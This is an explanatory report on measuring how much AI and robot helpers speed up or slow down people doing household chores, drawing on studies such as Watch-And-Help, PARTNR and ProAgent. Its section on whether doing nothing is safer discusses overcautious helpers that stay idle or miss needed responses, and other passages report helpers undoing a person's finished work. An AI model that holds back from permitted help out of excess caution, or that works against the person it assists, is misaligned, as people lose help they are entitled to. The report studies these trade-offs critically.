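In the furniture task, the GPT-4 helper raised the score by 52 points over the frail person working alone. A random helper raised it by 31, because almost any helper of normal strength is useful to someone who can't lift a sofa. The GPT-4 helper's planning added the other 21. For the child with the high destination, the GPT-4 helper beat the random one by only three points, although the oracle's result shows that a better helper could have done much more.

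An oracle isn't a true upper limit. CHAIC's oracle follows the same handwritten rules as the rule-based helper but has better information, and a better planner with the same information might beat it. An oracle is also an unfair standard for a new robot, since no real helper has complete information about an unfamiliar kitchen.

A second human is the more natural standard. Two people laying a table know how kitchens are usually arranged and can ask each other questions, but neither can see inside closed cabinets. PARTNR includes pairs of people for this comparison. An easier substitute is a second copy of the program that plays the main agent. In the CoELA tests, two copies of Alice's planner needed 75 steps where one needed 111, a saving of about a third. Even partners who plan alike don't halve the number of steps, because both may search the same room or cross the apartment for one last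 item. A helper with a speedup of 0.5 may be doing about as well as a second person would, even if someone who expected 1 would find it mediocre.

Each comparison suits a different purpose. A household deciding whether to buy the robot needs to know how it compares with having no helper, and perhaps with having a human one. A researcher who claims that a robot understands people's goals needs to show that it beats a random helper by a wide margin.

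### How noisy is the baseline?

The measured human-alone baseline varies between runs because Alice's planner guesses where hidden objects are. She may open the right cabinet first in one run and last in the next. If the researcher is careless, this variation alone can produce an apparent speedup.

Suppose Alice takes either 80 or 120 steps, with equal chance, and Bob does nothing. Dividing each possible solo step count by each possible assisted step count gives ratios of 1, 0.67, 1.5 and 1, which average about 1.04, so Bob appears to make Alice 4% faster. This error arises because a short assisted run raises the ratio by more than a long one lowers it. Averaging the step counts before dividing gives 100 steps in both conditions and a speedup of zero.

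For computer programs, *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends repeating each test several times, averaging the repeats, and only then forming a ratio and combining it with the ratios from other tests. Nematallah's distinction between two uses of a mean explains why these steps need separate treatment. Averaging repeated runs of one chore estimates how long that chore takes, while averaging across chores produces a score for the helper. The right way to average across chores depends on what the score is for.

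Repeated runs cost money when a commercial language model controls the helper. Zhang and colleagues ran the planner pairs five times but CoELA only once, so the 59 steps with CoELA come from a single pass through ten chores. The gap between 111 and 59 steps is probably too large to be due to chance in that single run. The gap between 59 steps for Alice's planner with CoELA and 57 for two copies of CoELA is too small to interpret.

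With real people the baseline is even noisier, because people differ. Puig and colleagues had two people do each of 30 chores alone and used their average as the baseline. If both took 120 steps on a chore where most people take 100, a robot that made no difference would get a speedup of +0.20. Across 30 chores some of these errors cancel out, but the result for any single chore means little. Testing the same person with and without the robot removes the differences between people, but the second attempt is likely to be quicker whatever the robot does, because the person remembers where things were. Researchers can vary the order and the apartment to reduce this effect.

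A low baseline is especially sensitive to noise. Du and colleagues report the no-helper results in two tables, and the figures differ by one percentage point on three tasks. This difference hardly matters when the person moves 37% of the objects in one table and 38% in the other. But for the wheelchair user among obstacles, using 8% instead of 7% raises the baseline by about a seventh.

### Steps, frames and seconds

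A speedup in steps equals the speedup in time only if a step lasts equally long with and without the helper. In Watch-And-Help, the simulator waits until both characters have chosen an action, then carries out both actions together. The step count is therefore the same whether the helper takes ten seconds or a tenth of a second to choose. It also stays the same if a real robot would take twenty seconds to pick up a wine glass that Alice could pick up in one.

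Measuring speedup in time instead of steps can reverse a result. Suppose a chore takes Alice 100 steps alone, at one second each. With Bob it takes 60 steps, so the speedup in steps is +0.67. But if Bob's computing stretches every step to two seconds, the chore takes 120 seconds instead of 100, and the speedup in time is −0.17. Bob saves time only if the average step takes less than about 1.7 seconds.

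A real Alice would keep working, not freeze, while Bob was thinking, and he would reach the cabinet after she had emptied it. The lost time would then appear as wasted trips by Bob and fewer steps saved. Freedman and Williams discuss this delay between a person's action and the robot's response, and note that collaboration feels more fluid when it is short. They also suggest total time in seconds as an alternative measure of cost.

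Some simulators come closer to real time. CHAIC counts frames instead of steps, and an action can take several frames, so a slow action adds more to the count than a quick one. In the CoELA tests, sending a message takes time, so a helper that sends many messages loses time to them. Zhang and colleagues found that switching off messages between two AI agents made no significant difference to the step count, which suggests that talking saved roughly as much time as it took. If messages had taken no time, as in some other simulators, talking would probably have looked more useful than it was.

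### How often does the helper make things worse?

Even a well-chosen average doesn't show how gains and losses are spread across chores. Suppose ten chores each take Alice 100 steps alone. One helper cuts every chore to 80 steps. Another cuts eight of them to 50 but raises the other two to 200. Both reduce the total from 1,000 steps to 800. The second helper has a much higher mean speedup, +0.70 against +0.25, but it makes one chore in five take twice as long. Alice might reasonably prefer the first, especially if she can't tell in advance which chores the second will slow down.

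In research on AI advice, this kind of damage is called counterfactual harm. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies people who consult an AI system about a question such as a medical diagnosis. The person proposes a set of possible answers, and the system returns a revised set. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's set contained the right answer and the revised set doesn't. The harm is counterfactual because it is judged against what would have happened without the AI. A separate requirement, complementarity, is that the system should supply the right answer when the person has missed it.

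The user sets a separate limit for each requirement, so a system can't make up for making good answers worse by fixing bad ones, as it could if it were scored only on average accuracy. Noorani and colleagues found that tightening or loosening these limits predictably changed people's accuracy, both in simulated conversations and when real people solved picture puzzles.

The same two rates make sense for chores: the share of chores Alice would have finished alone that fail with Bob, and the share she would have failed alone that succeed with him. Watch-And-Help doesn't report these rates, but its multi-activity results put limits on the first. Failures rose from about 23 in 500 episodes when Alice worked alone to about 57 with the planner as Bob. If Bob rescued none of her 23 failures, he spoiled 34 of her 477 successes, or 7%. If he rescued all 23, he must have spoiled 57, or 12%. The success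 rate is the same in both cases, even though Bob rescues and spoils more episodes in the second.

A full count needs matched episodes, in which the same chore is done in the same apartment from the same starting point, once with the helper and once without. Simulators suit this well because they can reset the home exactly. Matching is even easier in a conversation, because the person gives an answer before seeing the AI's. In a real kitchen, researchers can't observe the same evening both with and without the helper, so they have to estimate the rate from groups of similar chores.

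Noise also inflates the share of episodes made worse. If Alice's solo times vary by luck, a Bob who does nothing will seem to slow her down in nearly half of the matched pairs. The researcher can run the solo condition twice, count how often the second run is slower than the first, and check whether Alice is slower more often with Bob. It also helps to set a threshold for harm, such as 20% more steps, so that a chore that ran two steps over doesn't count.

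A helper can do less harm by waiting until it is surer of the goal, but it then has less time to help. Freedman and Williams show this with RIKER, a program that controls a robot while keeping the chance of failure below a set limit. They ran 2,100 simulations of a breakfast in which the person wants oatmeal, cereal or waffles and the robot has to guess which. A cautious robot watched for longer before acting and had lower average helpfulness, while a bolder one saved more time but started on the wrong breakfast more often. Each simulation stops when the robot makes that mistake and counts helpfulness only up to then, so the bolder robot's average leaves out the time the person would need to clear away the wrong food and start again.

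## How does a capable helper slow a person down?

Interference is any helper behaviour that adds steps to the main agent's work. A helper can interfere even when it handles every object well. For example, a robot that makes excellent waffles for someone who wanted oatmeal leaves that person with more to do. If a helper adds more steps than it saves, the speedup is negative.

### Pursuing the wrong goal

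In Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues tested what happens when Bob, a capable helper, has the wrong goal. They took their best planner, which helps Alice when it infers her goal from a demonstration, and gave it a random goal instead. Bob could still search rooms, open cabinets and put objects where he intended, but he hindered Alice and often undid what she had finished. Their goals conflicted in 40% of episodes, and in 65% when Alice was putting away groceries or preparing a meal.

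The lists of possible goals probably explain the higher figure. Eight kinds of item can belong on the dinner table for a meal, and seven of them, including the cupcake, the apple and the juice, can also belong in the fridge as groceries. Five can belong on the coffee table in the reading activity. A Bob working on the wrong activity will therefore often try to put the same food in a different place. Plates and glasses can belong only on the dinner table or in the dishwasher. If the five activities were equally common in the test, the conflict rate in the other three must have averaged about 23%.

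Some of these conflicts never end, because the program playing Alice keeps competing with Bob for the same object, whereas a real person left a disputed wine glass until last.

A helper with the wrong goal slows a person down more if it is skilled. Suppose Alice has put a plate on the table, and the dishwasher is six metres away. If Bob, her helper, puts the plate in the dishwasher, she needs about 15 steps to fetch it back. A clumsy Bob who succeeds once in ten attempts adds an average of 1.5 steps per attempt, while a skilled Bob who always succeeds adds 15. With the right goal, the same skill would save her a similar number of steps.

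A Bob who acts at random seldom does this kind of damage. He has 167 possible actions at an average step, so he is unlikely to pick the right sequence to grab a plate, carry it to another room and put it away. Opening a cabinet takes only one action, so even a random Bob can save Alice some searching. Suppose the wine glass is equally likely to be in any of eight closed cabinets. Alone, Alice opens an average of 4.5 cabinets to find it. If Bob has already opened four at random, there is an even chance that she sees the glass immediately. Otherwise she opens an average of 2.5 of the remaining four, so her average across both cases is 1.25.

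### Competing for objects and space

Two agents with the same goal can both start on the same part of it. If the table needs one more plate, Alice and Bob may both set off for the nearest one. If Bob gets there first, Alice has wasted a walk across the apartment.

Puig and colleagues reduced this problem in a version of the planner that receives Alice's true goal. It predicts which predicate she will work on next and removes that predicate from Bob's list. Apart from the oracles, this was the best helper they tested, partly because it avoided redundant actions and collisions. The version that infers her goal doesn't do this, so the difference between the two may come partly from better coordination, not just from knowing the goal.

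Bob can also block Alice's path by accident, because he can't predict where she will walk. To keep the search small, the Watch-And-Help planners choose which object to fetch without planning the exact route. For the grid-world tests in MindZero, Zhang and colleagues programmed the helper with fixed rules to yield to the person, keep paths clear and avoid deadlocks.

Stopping may not be enough for a physical robot, because its arm can still be where the person wants to reach. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work near people, describes an early version of a waste-sorting task in which human operators controlled the robot and paused it whenever a person approached. A robot running a control program trained on these recordings frequently collided with the person. When the operators backed the robot away instead, the program learned to avoid people.

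A robot can also slow a person down by trying to stay out of the way. Freedman and Williams imagine a robot that walks around the edge of a carpet to avoid someone vacuuming, but it trips over the cord and unplugs the vacuum. The person has to stop and plug it back in.

### False beliefs and repeated work

People save time at home by remembering where things are, and a helper that moves things can make those memories wrong. Suppose Alice sees a wine glass in a kitchen cabinet and then goes to the living room for a book. While she is away, Bob carries the glass to the dinner table in another room. Alice walks back to the kitchen, opens the cabinet and finds it empty.

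Bob did exactly what Alice wanted, but she still made an extra trip because of him. If he had put the glass somewhere she didn't want it, she would also have had to search for it. Puig and colleagues list false beliefs among the ways that one agent's actions affect the other. Both here and when Bob helps by opening cabinets, he changes something that Alice uses to plan. The change helps her if she can see it but may slow her down if she can't.

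Bob may also repeat work because he doesn't know what Alice has done. If she checks three empty cabinets while he is in another room, he may later open the same three. This wastes his time but not necessarily hers, so it usually makes him less useful without making the speedup negative. It becomes interference when Alice repeats Bob's work, for example by opening a cabinet he has already emptied and closed. Repeated work may also be one reason two programs needed more steps than one in PARTNR.

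The test affects whether these problems appear. In Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues let both agents observe the full state of the home, so Alice always knows that Bob has moved the glass. A helper could do well on this test and still cause false beliefs in a real kitchen, where cupboards are closed and people leave the room.

### Acting at the wrong moment

A robot can understand a person's goal perfectly and still slow them down by acting too early, for example by clearing away a chopping board they are still using. Human helpers also have to judge when to step in. *DYAD* (2026) records 20 sessions in which a trained helper assists someone assembling a gearbox. The helper gives people 5 to 10 seconds to correct themselves, steps in after a visible stall, and avoids repeating a cue unless there is an immediate error.

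Robots that help too quickly may annoy people. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), nine of the 20 participants worried that the robot would help too soon. Six said this could be annoying and make the collaboration less efficient, and that an expert might want the robot to wait longer. These figures count participants' opinions about what would happen and don't measure actual delays.

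Watch-And-Help would not measure much of this slowdown. If Bob interrupts Alice and she loses her train of thought for twenty seconds, the step count can stay the same.

Several newer tests measure timing directly. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that control a robot arm around a simulated person. In its 13 tasks, the person plays one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do, for instance by pointing. A collaborator shares the work, as in handing over an object. An intruder disrupts the task, and the robot has to keep a safe distance and recover. The scores cover success, synchronisation with the person, reaction time, whether events happen in the right order, and safety. The table gives the results for GR00T N1.5, which had the highest or joint-highest success rate in every role.

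| Person's role | Success rate | Synchronisation | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.667 |
| Collaborator | 0.500 | 0.394 | 1.000 |
| Intruder | 0.100 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

All three programs that Liu and colleagues tested had a success rate of 0.100 with an intruder, despite perfect scores for order. They kept to the original plan after the person had made it obsolete. With an instructor, the robot often misread the cue or started before the person had finished giving it. With a collaborator, it often chose the right action but moved too early or too late.

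Fast reactions didn't guarantee good timing. On the collaborator tasks, the program with the shortest response delay (0.078, against 0.207 for GR00T) also had the lowest success rate, 0.371.

Training can fix some of these errors. In *HABIT*, a robot learned to act before the person pointed at anything, because the people in its training data always pointed immediately after giving the instruction. Adding random delays of up to 30 seconds to the data fixed this, and the robot then waited steadily for gestures that came as much as four minutes later. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on a physical arm, which succeeded in 3 of 30 trials after training on real demonstrations alone and in 13 of 30 when it trained on simulated interactions first.

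HRIBench has no human-alone baseline, so its scores can identify a badly timed handover without showing how much time the person lost.

In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) study systems that decide for themselves when to step in, such as a kitchen assistant that notices a pot about to boil over. Their system, ProAgent, uses one model to decide when to act and another to decide what to say or do. In one test, the timing model watched video and had to respond within two seconds of the right moment. It succeeded on 143 of 250 questions, responded too early on 71 and too late on 10, and never responded on 26. Two thirds of its errors were therefore early responses.

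They also tested 60 situations in which a small robot called Reachy Mini had to give guidance, warn of a risk or respond to someone's needs. The table shows how many seconds, on average, each system was from the right moment.

| System | Guidance | Warning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 | 1.62 | 9.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.56 | 4.08 | 11.06 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 | 21.39 | 10.09 |

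ProAgent also completed more of the required events, scoring 0.85 to 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for Gemini 3. The timing error combines early and late interventions, though their effects differ. A warning twenty seconds early may only irritate the person, but one twenty seconds late may come after the pot has boiled over.

Some of the lateness comes from computing time, so a model that understands the situation well can still respond too late. In a separate video test by Yang and colleagues, three large commercial models took 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, including network time, compared with about one second for ProAgent.

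### How NOPA decides when to help

Most of these problems are worse when a helper commits to one guess about the goal. NOPA, the method that Puig and colleagues introduced with Online Watch-And-Help, keeps many guesses and looks for something useful to do under most of them. It works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the home at the start with the home now and proposes 20 candidate goals, such as two plates and two forks on the kitchen table.
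2. For each candidate, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps if that were the goal.
3. When the person acts, NOPA rejects every candidate whose predicted plan doesn't include the action. If none are left, or the 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 more.
4. NOPA collects possible sub-goals from the predicted plans and the final goals. It also includes the original positions of objects, so that the helper can put things back.
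5. It gives each sub-goal a value, chooses the highest and takes the first action towards it. Then the cycle starts again.

In one episode, the person walks towards the dishwasher, so NOPA rejects goals that involve the apples and salmon elsewhere in the kitchen. At step 8 the person picks up a fork, and NOPA infers with high confidence that the person is setting a table for at least one. The helper stays still until then, when it goes to fetch a plate. At step 10 the person walks to the kitchen table, which shows the location, and further actions show that the table is for three.

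The value of a sub-goal has three parts:

`value = p × max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − L_helper − 5 × added disturbance`

Here p is the share of remaining candidates that include the sub-goal, L_person is the number of steps the person would need to reach it, and L_helper is the number the helper would need. The first part is the expected saving, and the second penalizes the helper's own work. The third penalizes any additional difference between the home and its starting state. The first two parts have a weight of 1.

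Suppose the person needs 30 steps to fetch a plate and the helper needs 10. Without the disturbance term, the value of helping is 20p − 10. Doing nothing has a value of zero, because objects still in their original places take no steps to put back, so helping is better only if p is above 0.5. In general, p must exceed L_helper / (L_person − L_helper). The table shows the threshold when the person needs 30 steps.

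| Steps the helper needs | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 0.20 |
| 10 | above 0.50 |
| 12 | above 0.67 |
| 15 | helping never pays |

In the last row, the helper could save the person 15 steps by taking 15 itself. The formula rules out helping even if the helper is certain of the goal, because it counts the helper's steps as much as the person's. Someone whose robot would otherwise stand idle might prefer to give the robot's steps less weight.

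The disturbance term raises the threshold further. If moving one plate counts as one unit of disturbance, the value in the main example falls to 20p − 15, so p has to exceed 0.75. The same term also rewards the helper for tidying up. Putting back an unneeded fork removes one unit of disturbance, so it is worth 5 minus the steps it takes.

NOPA needs less agreement among candidates to act on distant sub-goals. It predicts the person's movements only 15 steps ahead, and if a sub-goal appears only in a candidate's final goal, it assumes the person would need 100 steps. For a helper 10 steps away, the threshold without the disturbance term drops to 10/90, or 0.11, so agreement among three of 20 candidates is enough.

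Handing an object to the person is often safer than guessing where it goes. Suppose half the candidates put the plates on the kitchen table and half put them on the coffee table. The person picks up the plates in all of the candidates, so the helper can bring them to the person with little risk of being wrong.

With a simulated main agent, NOPA had a higher average speedup than every method Puig and colleagues compared it with, including a planner that always acted on the most probable goal. The oracle helper, which had access to the true goal, had a speedup of 1.29. If the speedup were the same on every chore, a chore that took 100 steps alone would take about 44 with help. Adding one helper more than doubled the speed, which is odd. Averaging ratios may have inflated the figure, and the program controlling the main agent doesn't always plan well alone.

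A version of NOPA that never put things back caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home but was only slightly slower. A developer who scored robots only on speedup would therefore have little reason to make them tidy up, although people may object to the mess.

In MindZero, Zhang and colleagues later ran NOPA's planner with different ways of guessing the goal. A random goal gave a speedup of −0.022, so the main agent was slightly slower with help. The speedup was 0.094 when GPT-5.2 guessed the goal, 0.177 with Gemini-3-Flash, and 0.191 with the best MindZero model, which they trained specifically to infer goals.

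They also measured how much the speedup shrinks when the model commits to a goal too early. When the model proposed only one goal at a time, the speedup fell from 0.191 to 0.103. It fell to 0.052 when they removed the part of training that rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open.

Helpers that never settled on a goal did no better. In MindZero's simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both had a speedup of zero, the same as a helper that stood still. Their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning around and failed to pick up an object before the task ended.

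### Is it safer to do nothing?

NOPA weighs the benefit of acting against its cost. RIKER, the robot controller in the breakfast simulations, instead starts from a limit on the risk of failure. For each breakfast, the robot can start immediately or wait briefly and watch the person. Freedman and Williams ran 50 simulations at each risk limit.

Average helpfulness dropped when the limit fell to around 0.5. The drop was probably abrupt because the robot had only these two options, and a stricter limit rules out the quick start. Freedman and Williams note that when the robot isn't sure it can help, the safest action is often to do nothing, which brings the total effort close to that of the person working alone.

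One objection to scoring harm at all is that ranking helpers by how seldom they make things worse would put an idle robot first. A robot that never moves will never undo finished work, make someone's memory out of date, or start the wrong breakfast.

The objection is correct about scores that count only harm. Yang and colleagues provide an example in a test with 200 videos, where each system had a general role, such as cooking assistant, and had to decide when to speak. They counted false triggers, which are responses given at times when the reference answers didn't call for one. They also calculated F1, which combines the share of a system's responses that were called for with the share of needed responses that it gave.

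| System | False triggers per minute | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispider | 0.05 | 1.09% |
| ProAgent | 0.18 | 33.45% |
| LiveStar | 7.65 | 31.98% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 19.48 | 28.74% |

Dispider interrupted without cause only once every 20 minutes, but it missed almost everything it should have responded to. LiveStar had nearly the same F1 as ProAgent, yet it interrupted without cause about every eight seconds. Neither F1 nor the false-trigger count alone would identify the system most people would want in their kitchen. The false-trigger count also somewhat overstates needless interruptions, because the reference answers don't include every moment when a comment might have been useful.

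Speedup is less vulnerable to the objection because an idle helper scores zero, which reasonably places it below any helper that saves time and above any that wastes it. Researchers who add a separate penalty or limit for harm also need a matching requirement for benefit, so that a robot can't meet the standard by doing nothing. Noorani and colleagues include such a requirement in their work on AI advice.

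How cautious a helper should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Alice can fix a misplaced fork in a few steps, so a helper setting the table can act on a fairly uncertain guess. If it might throw away food she was saving, it should wait for better evidence, even if that makes the chore slower on average.

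## Do helpers speed up real people?

In small studies from 2020 to 2024, good helpers generally made people faster or let more of them finish in time. But in the largest study, which used PARTNR tasks, one helper slowed people down on one set of 1,000 tasks and sped them up on another. In all of these studies, people controlled a character in a simulated home with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual-reality headset, so none of them tested how much a physical robot helps someone in a real home.

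### Do people behave like the program that stands in for them?

After testing helpers with a program controlling Alice, Puig and colleagues tested whether the Watch-And-Help results would hold for real people. Six people first controlled Alice without a helper. They did 30 chores from the test set, six from each of the five activities, and two people did each chore. People took slightly fewer steps than the program, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

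Another 12 people then did the same 30 chores with three different helpers, in 90 trials, one for each pairing of chore and helper. The planner and the random-goal helper came from the simulated tests. The third helper, a hybrid, used a trained program to choose the next predicate and a planner to carry it out. After each trial, people rated from 1 to 7 how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it to do its job.

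The three helpers ranked in the same order as in simulation, and people's ratings agreed with the objective scores. The main difference was that people working with the random-goal helper succeeded more often than the program did. They noticed that Bob might have a different goal, so they finished the rest of the chore before returning to the disputed object.

This tactic works partly because an episode ends as soon as everything is on the table. Suppose Bob keeps moving the wine glass to the dishwasher. If Alice puts the glass on the table last, the episode ends before he can take it away again. At home, he could still clear it away while she sat down to eat.

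For the planner and the hybrid helper, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference in reward between helping people and helping the program (p = 0.1 and p = 0.62). With only one trial per chore, the planner's p-value is weak evidence that the program is a good substitute for a person.

Puig and colleagues ran a smaller test of NOPA, the helper that keeps many guesses about the goal. They recruited ten people who had never used the system and ran 40 trials on ten episodes. In each trial, the person worked alone, with NOPA, with a planner that acted on the most probable goal, or with a planner that had a random goal. People didn't know which helper they had. The helpers again ranked in the same order as in simulation, and NOPA's speedup with real people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person (p = 0.40).

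Forty trials across ten episodes and four conditions works out to about one trial per combination. This makes the baseline noisy, so the ranking of the helpers is more reliable than the size of their speedups.

In the Habitat 3.0 study, Puig and colleagues compared each pair's efficiency with that of the person working alone. Robots with learned behaviour made real people more efficient than they were alone. The robots had done the same for simulated partners, including ones they had not trained with. This shows that a robot can divide work usefully when it already has the goal.

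These rankings of helpers are out of date, because the helpers were planners and small neural networks, and researchers now mostly test language models. What people did when a helper got in their way is still relevant, because it depends much less on the technology.

### Helping with information

A helper can also save someone steps by telling them where things are. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built a helper that estimates what the person believes and decides whether a message is worth sending:

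`value of a message = change in the person's expected plan − cost of talking`

The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Staying silent has a value of zero, so the helper talks only if the message would change the plan enough to outweigh the penalty for speaking. For example, if the person opens the fridge to look for plates, the helper tells them the plates are on the coffee table. If the person were already walking to the coffee table, the helper would stay quiet because the message would change little.

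In 25 simulated household scenarios, GOMA finished in 20 steps on average, a speedup of 0.56. Ying and colleagues also tested a helper that shared random facts about objects the person hadn't seen. It sent 5.4 messages per episode, most of them irrelevant, but it was slightly faster than a silent helper because it occasionally mentioned something useful.

Twelve people each did five trials in random order, one alone and one with each of four helpers: GOMA, the random-facts helper, a silent helper and CoELA, the earlier helper based on GPT-4. GOMA again sped people up the most, but the random-facts helper did no better than the silent one. People had stopped paying attention to it. In simulation, the program playing the person used every message, so the simulation overstated how much the random facts would help real people.

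The size of these speedups is uncertain. The study had 20 scenarios but only 12 trials in which someone worked alone, so at least eight scenarios had no such trial to compare against.

People's ratings also depended on what the helpers told them. CoELA and GOMA inferred the goal by the same method, but people thought only GOMA understood it. GOMA told them things useful for their part of the task, whereas CoELA reported only its own progress. A rating of how well a helper knows the goal may therefore partly measure how well it communicates.

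In *Demonstrating HumanTHOR*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people virtual-reality headsets and 90 seconds to find an object and put it in a specified place, such as a remote control on a bed. Six people worked alone, six with a robot that explored the house by fixed rules, and six with an oracle robot that knew where everything was. Neither robot could carry anything. When a robot got close enough to detect the object, it sent the person a picture, and if the person accepted the message, a map appeared.

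| | No robot | Exploring robot | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 37 of 58 | 43 of 59 | 53 of 58 |
| Success rate | 63.8% | 72.9% | 91.4% |
| Time-weighted success rate | 46.7% | 54.3% | 66.7% |
| Person accepted a message | – | 56.0% | 90.0% |

If the groups were nearly equal in size, only the counts in the first row fit both the percentages and the total of 175 trials. The exploring robot's gain of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance, especially with only six people in each group. The oracle's gain of 28 points is much harder to explain by chance.

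The time-weighted rate scores a failed trial as zero and a successful one as less than one if the person took longer than the estimated minimum time. Dividing this rate by the success rate gives the average score for successful trials. That average is about 0.73 without a robot, 0.74 with the exploring robot and 0.73 with the oracle, so people who finished were about equally quick in all three groups. The robots raised the overall score by helping more people finish within 90 seconds.

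The successful trials with the oracle probably included harder tasks, which may hide some time savings. Wang and colleagues found that the quickest trials took about the same time in every group and that the robots helped mainly on hard tasks. On an easy task, such as finding a remote control that is already in view, a robot has little to report.

### The largest study gave two answers

For PARTNR, Chang and colleagues recruited 129 non-experts through an annotation company, and all completed a tutorial first. They did 1,000 tasks from the validation set, which developers use while building a helper, and 1,000 from the test set, which developers hold back for the final evaluation. Some people worked alone. In other trials, a second person or a language model controlled a robot that could carry things and open furniture, but couldn't wash dishes, fill cups or switch anything on.

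Both language models were versions of Llama 3.1. The 70B helper had 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and worked from written instructions. The 8B helper had 8 billion, and Chang and colleagues had trained it further on successful PARTNR episodes. The speedups below come from the average step counts.

| Who did the tasks | Steps, validation | Speedup | Steps, test | Speedup |
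|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | – | 3,938 | – |
| Two people | 2,370 | +0.29 | 2,668 | +0.48 |
| Person and 8B helper | 3,443 | −0.12 | 3,403 | +0.16 |
| Person and 70B helper | 4,268 | −0.29 | 4,080 | −0.03 |

On the validation set, both language models slowed people down. A second person controlling the same robot made the work faster, so the robot's physical limits can't explain the slowdown.

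Chang and colleagues write that the test set shows the same effect, but their figures don't support this. The 8B helper saved people 535 steps on average, about four times the standard error of the difference. The 70B helper added 142 steps, which is too close to the standard error of 132 to count as a clear slowdown. Combining the two sets gives a speedup of about +0.02 with the 8B helper, −0.16 with the 70B helper and +0.39 with a second person.

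Most of the change between the two sets is in the human-alone baseline. People working alone took 29% more steps on the test set, while people with the 8B helper took about the same number on both. Chang and colleagues think the test tasks are harder, and a harder task may leave more for a helper to do, as in the HumanTHOR study. The baseline could also have shifted because of who worked alone or how much practice they had.

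The validation results contain another small discrepancy. The paper's appendix text gives 3,275 steps with the 8B helper and 4,484 with the 70B helper, which don't match the table. With those figures, the speedups would be −0.07 and −0.32, so both helpers would still have slowed people down.

The harm would not have been visible from success rates alone. On the validation set, they were 93% for one person, 93% for two people, 92% with the 8B helper and 91% with the 70B helper. On the test set, two people were the fastest by far but had the lowest success rate, 85%, compared with 89% for one person.

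The success rates are also generous because people could attempt a task up to three times, with an explanation of what went wrong after each failure, and Chang and colleagues kept the successful attempt. If every attempt had a 59% chance of success, 93% of tasks would succeed within three attempts. The step counts seem to come from these successful attempts too, so they leave out time people lost in failed attempts with the robot.

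Even when the helpers slowed people down, they did some of the work. Chang and colleagues measured task offloading, the share of completed sub-tasks that the robot did. The 8B helper did 26% on both the validation and test sets, while the 70B helper did 16% on the validation set and 12% on the test set. When a second person controlled the robot, it did about 60% on both sets.

A person working with the 8B helper on the validation tasks therefore did about 74% of the sub-tasks, but the whole task took 13% more steps. That is about 53% more steps for each sub-task the person did. Offloading doesn't measure whether the person found the remaining work easier.

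### Was the robot slow or a poor partner?

Chang and colleagues give two likely reasons for the slowdown. The language models coordinated poorly, partly because they lost track of what their partner had done, and the 70B helper was slow to make decisions.

The best evidence for poor coordination comes from the simulated tests on the validation set, where the 70B model also played the person. The table compares one agent working alone with two agents under shared or separate control, with speedups relative to the single agent.

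| | Object locations hidden | Object locations known |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2,519 steps | 1,590 steps |
| Two agents, one planner | 2,298 (+0.10) | 1,347 (+0.18) |
| Two agents, separate planners | 3,295 (−0.24) | 1,916 (−0.17) |

Adding a second agent saved steps when one planner controlled both, but when each agent had its own planner, the pair was slower than a single agent. The model and the tasks were the same, so the slowdown came from splitting control between planners that had to predict each other's actions. It persisted when both planners had full information about where everything was, so duplicated searching can't be the whole explanation.

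The separate planners also wasted more actions. With object locations hidden, about 5% of a single agent's actions contributed nothing to the task, compared with 4% for two agents under one planner and 21% for two under separate planners. Agents repeated sub-tasks because they couldn't tell whether their partner had done them, and sometimes undid finished work.

Wasted actions explain the slowdown less well with real people. On the validation set, they made up 9% of actions for one person, 12% with the 70B helper, 13% with the 8B helper and 15% for two people, yet the two-person teams were the fastest. However, the measure combines both partners' actions, so a robot that does very little can't raise it much, even if most of its actions are useless.

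The 70B helper took 4.55 seconds to make each planning decision, and the 8B helper took 0.53. In simulation, the 8B helper succeeded less often on the test set (51% against 63%) and took slightly more steps. With real people on the same test set, however, it finished 677 steps sooner. Chang and colleagues conclude that fast decisions matter more than task success when a robot works with real people.

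A rough calculation suggests the delay is large enough to matter. People took three to five minutes per task, or about 10 to 17 simulator steps per second for someone working alone. In simulated validation tasks, the 70B helper made about 15 decisions per episode, which took roughly 69 seconds of planning, and the 8B helper made about 13, which took roughly 7 seconds. That difference equals about 630 to 1,060 steps, and the actual gap between the two helpers with real people was 824 steps. The match could be a coincidence, because people can keep working while a robot is planning.

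The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since the two models also differ in size and training. The study didn't test the 8B helper with an added four-second delay. If that delay had made people as slow as they were with the 70B helper, it would explain the difference.

Chang and colleagues also measured the number of steps before anyone picked up the first object. On the validation set, the first pickup came after 2,459 steps for people working alone and 2,165 with the 8B helper. The rest of the task took 588 steps alone and 1,278 with the helper. The pair therefore saved about 300 steps before the first pickup but took about 700 more afterward.

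Some of the loss may come from waiting at the end. If both partners had to declare that they had finished, as in the simulated tests, a person who had put everything in place would have to wait for a slow robot to declare it too. The figures may also be unreliable, because it is odd that people working alone spent four fifths of the task without picking anything up.

### Have newer models changed the result?

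Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and current models are much more capable, so the PARTNR speedups can't be used to judge how well today's best helper would do. A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used newer models and compared real people working with a helper to a person working alone.

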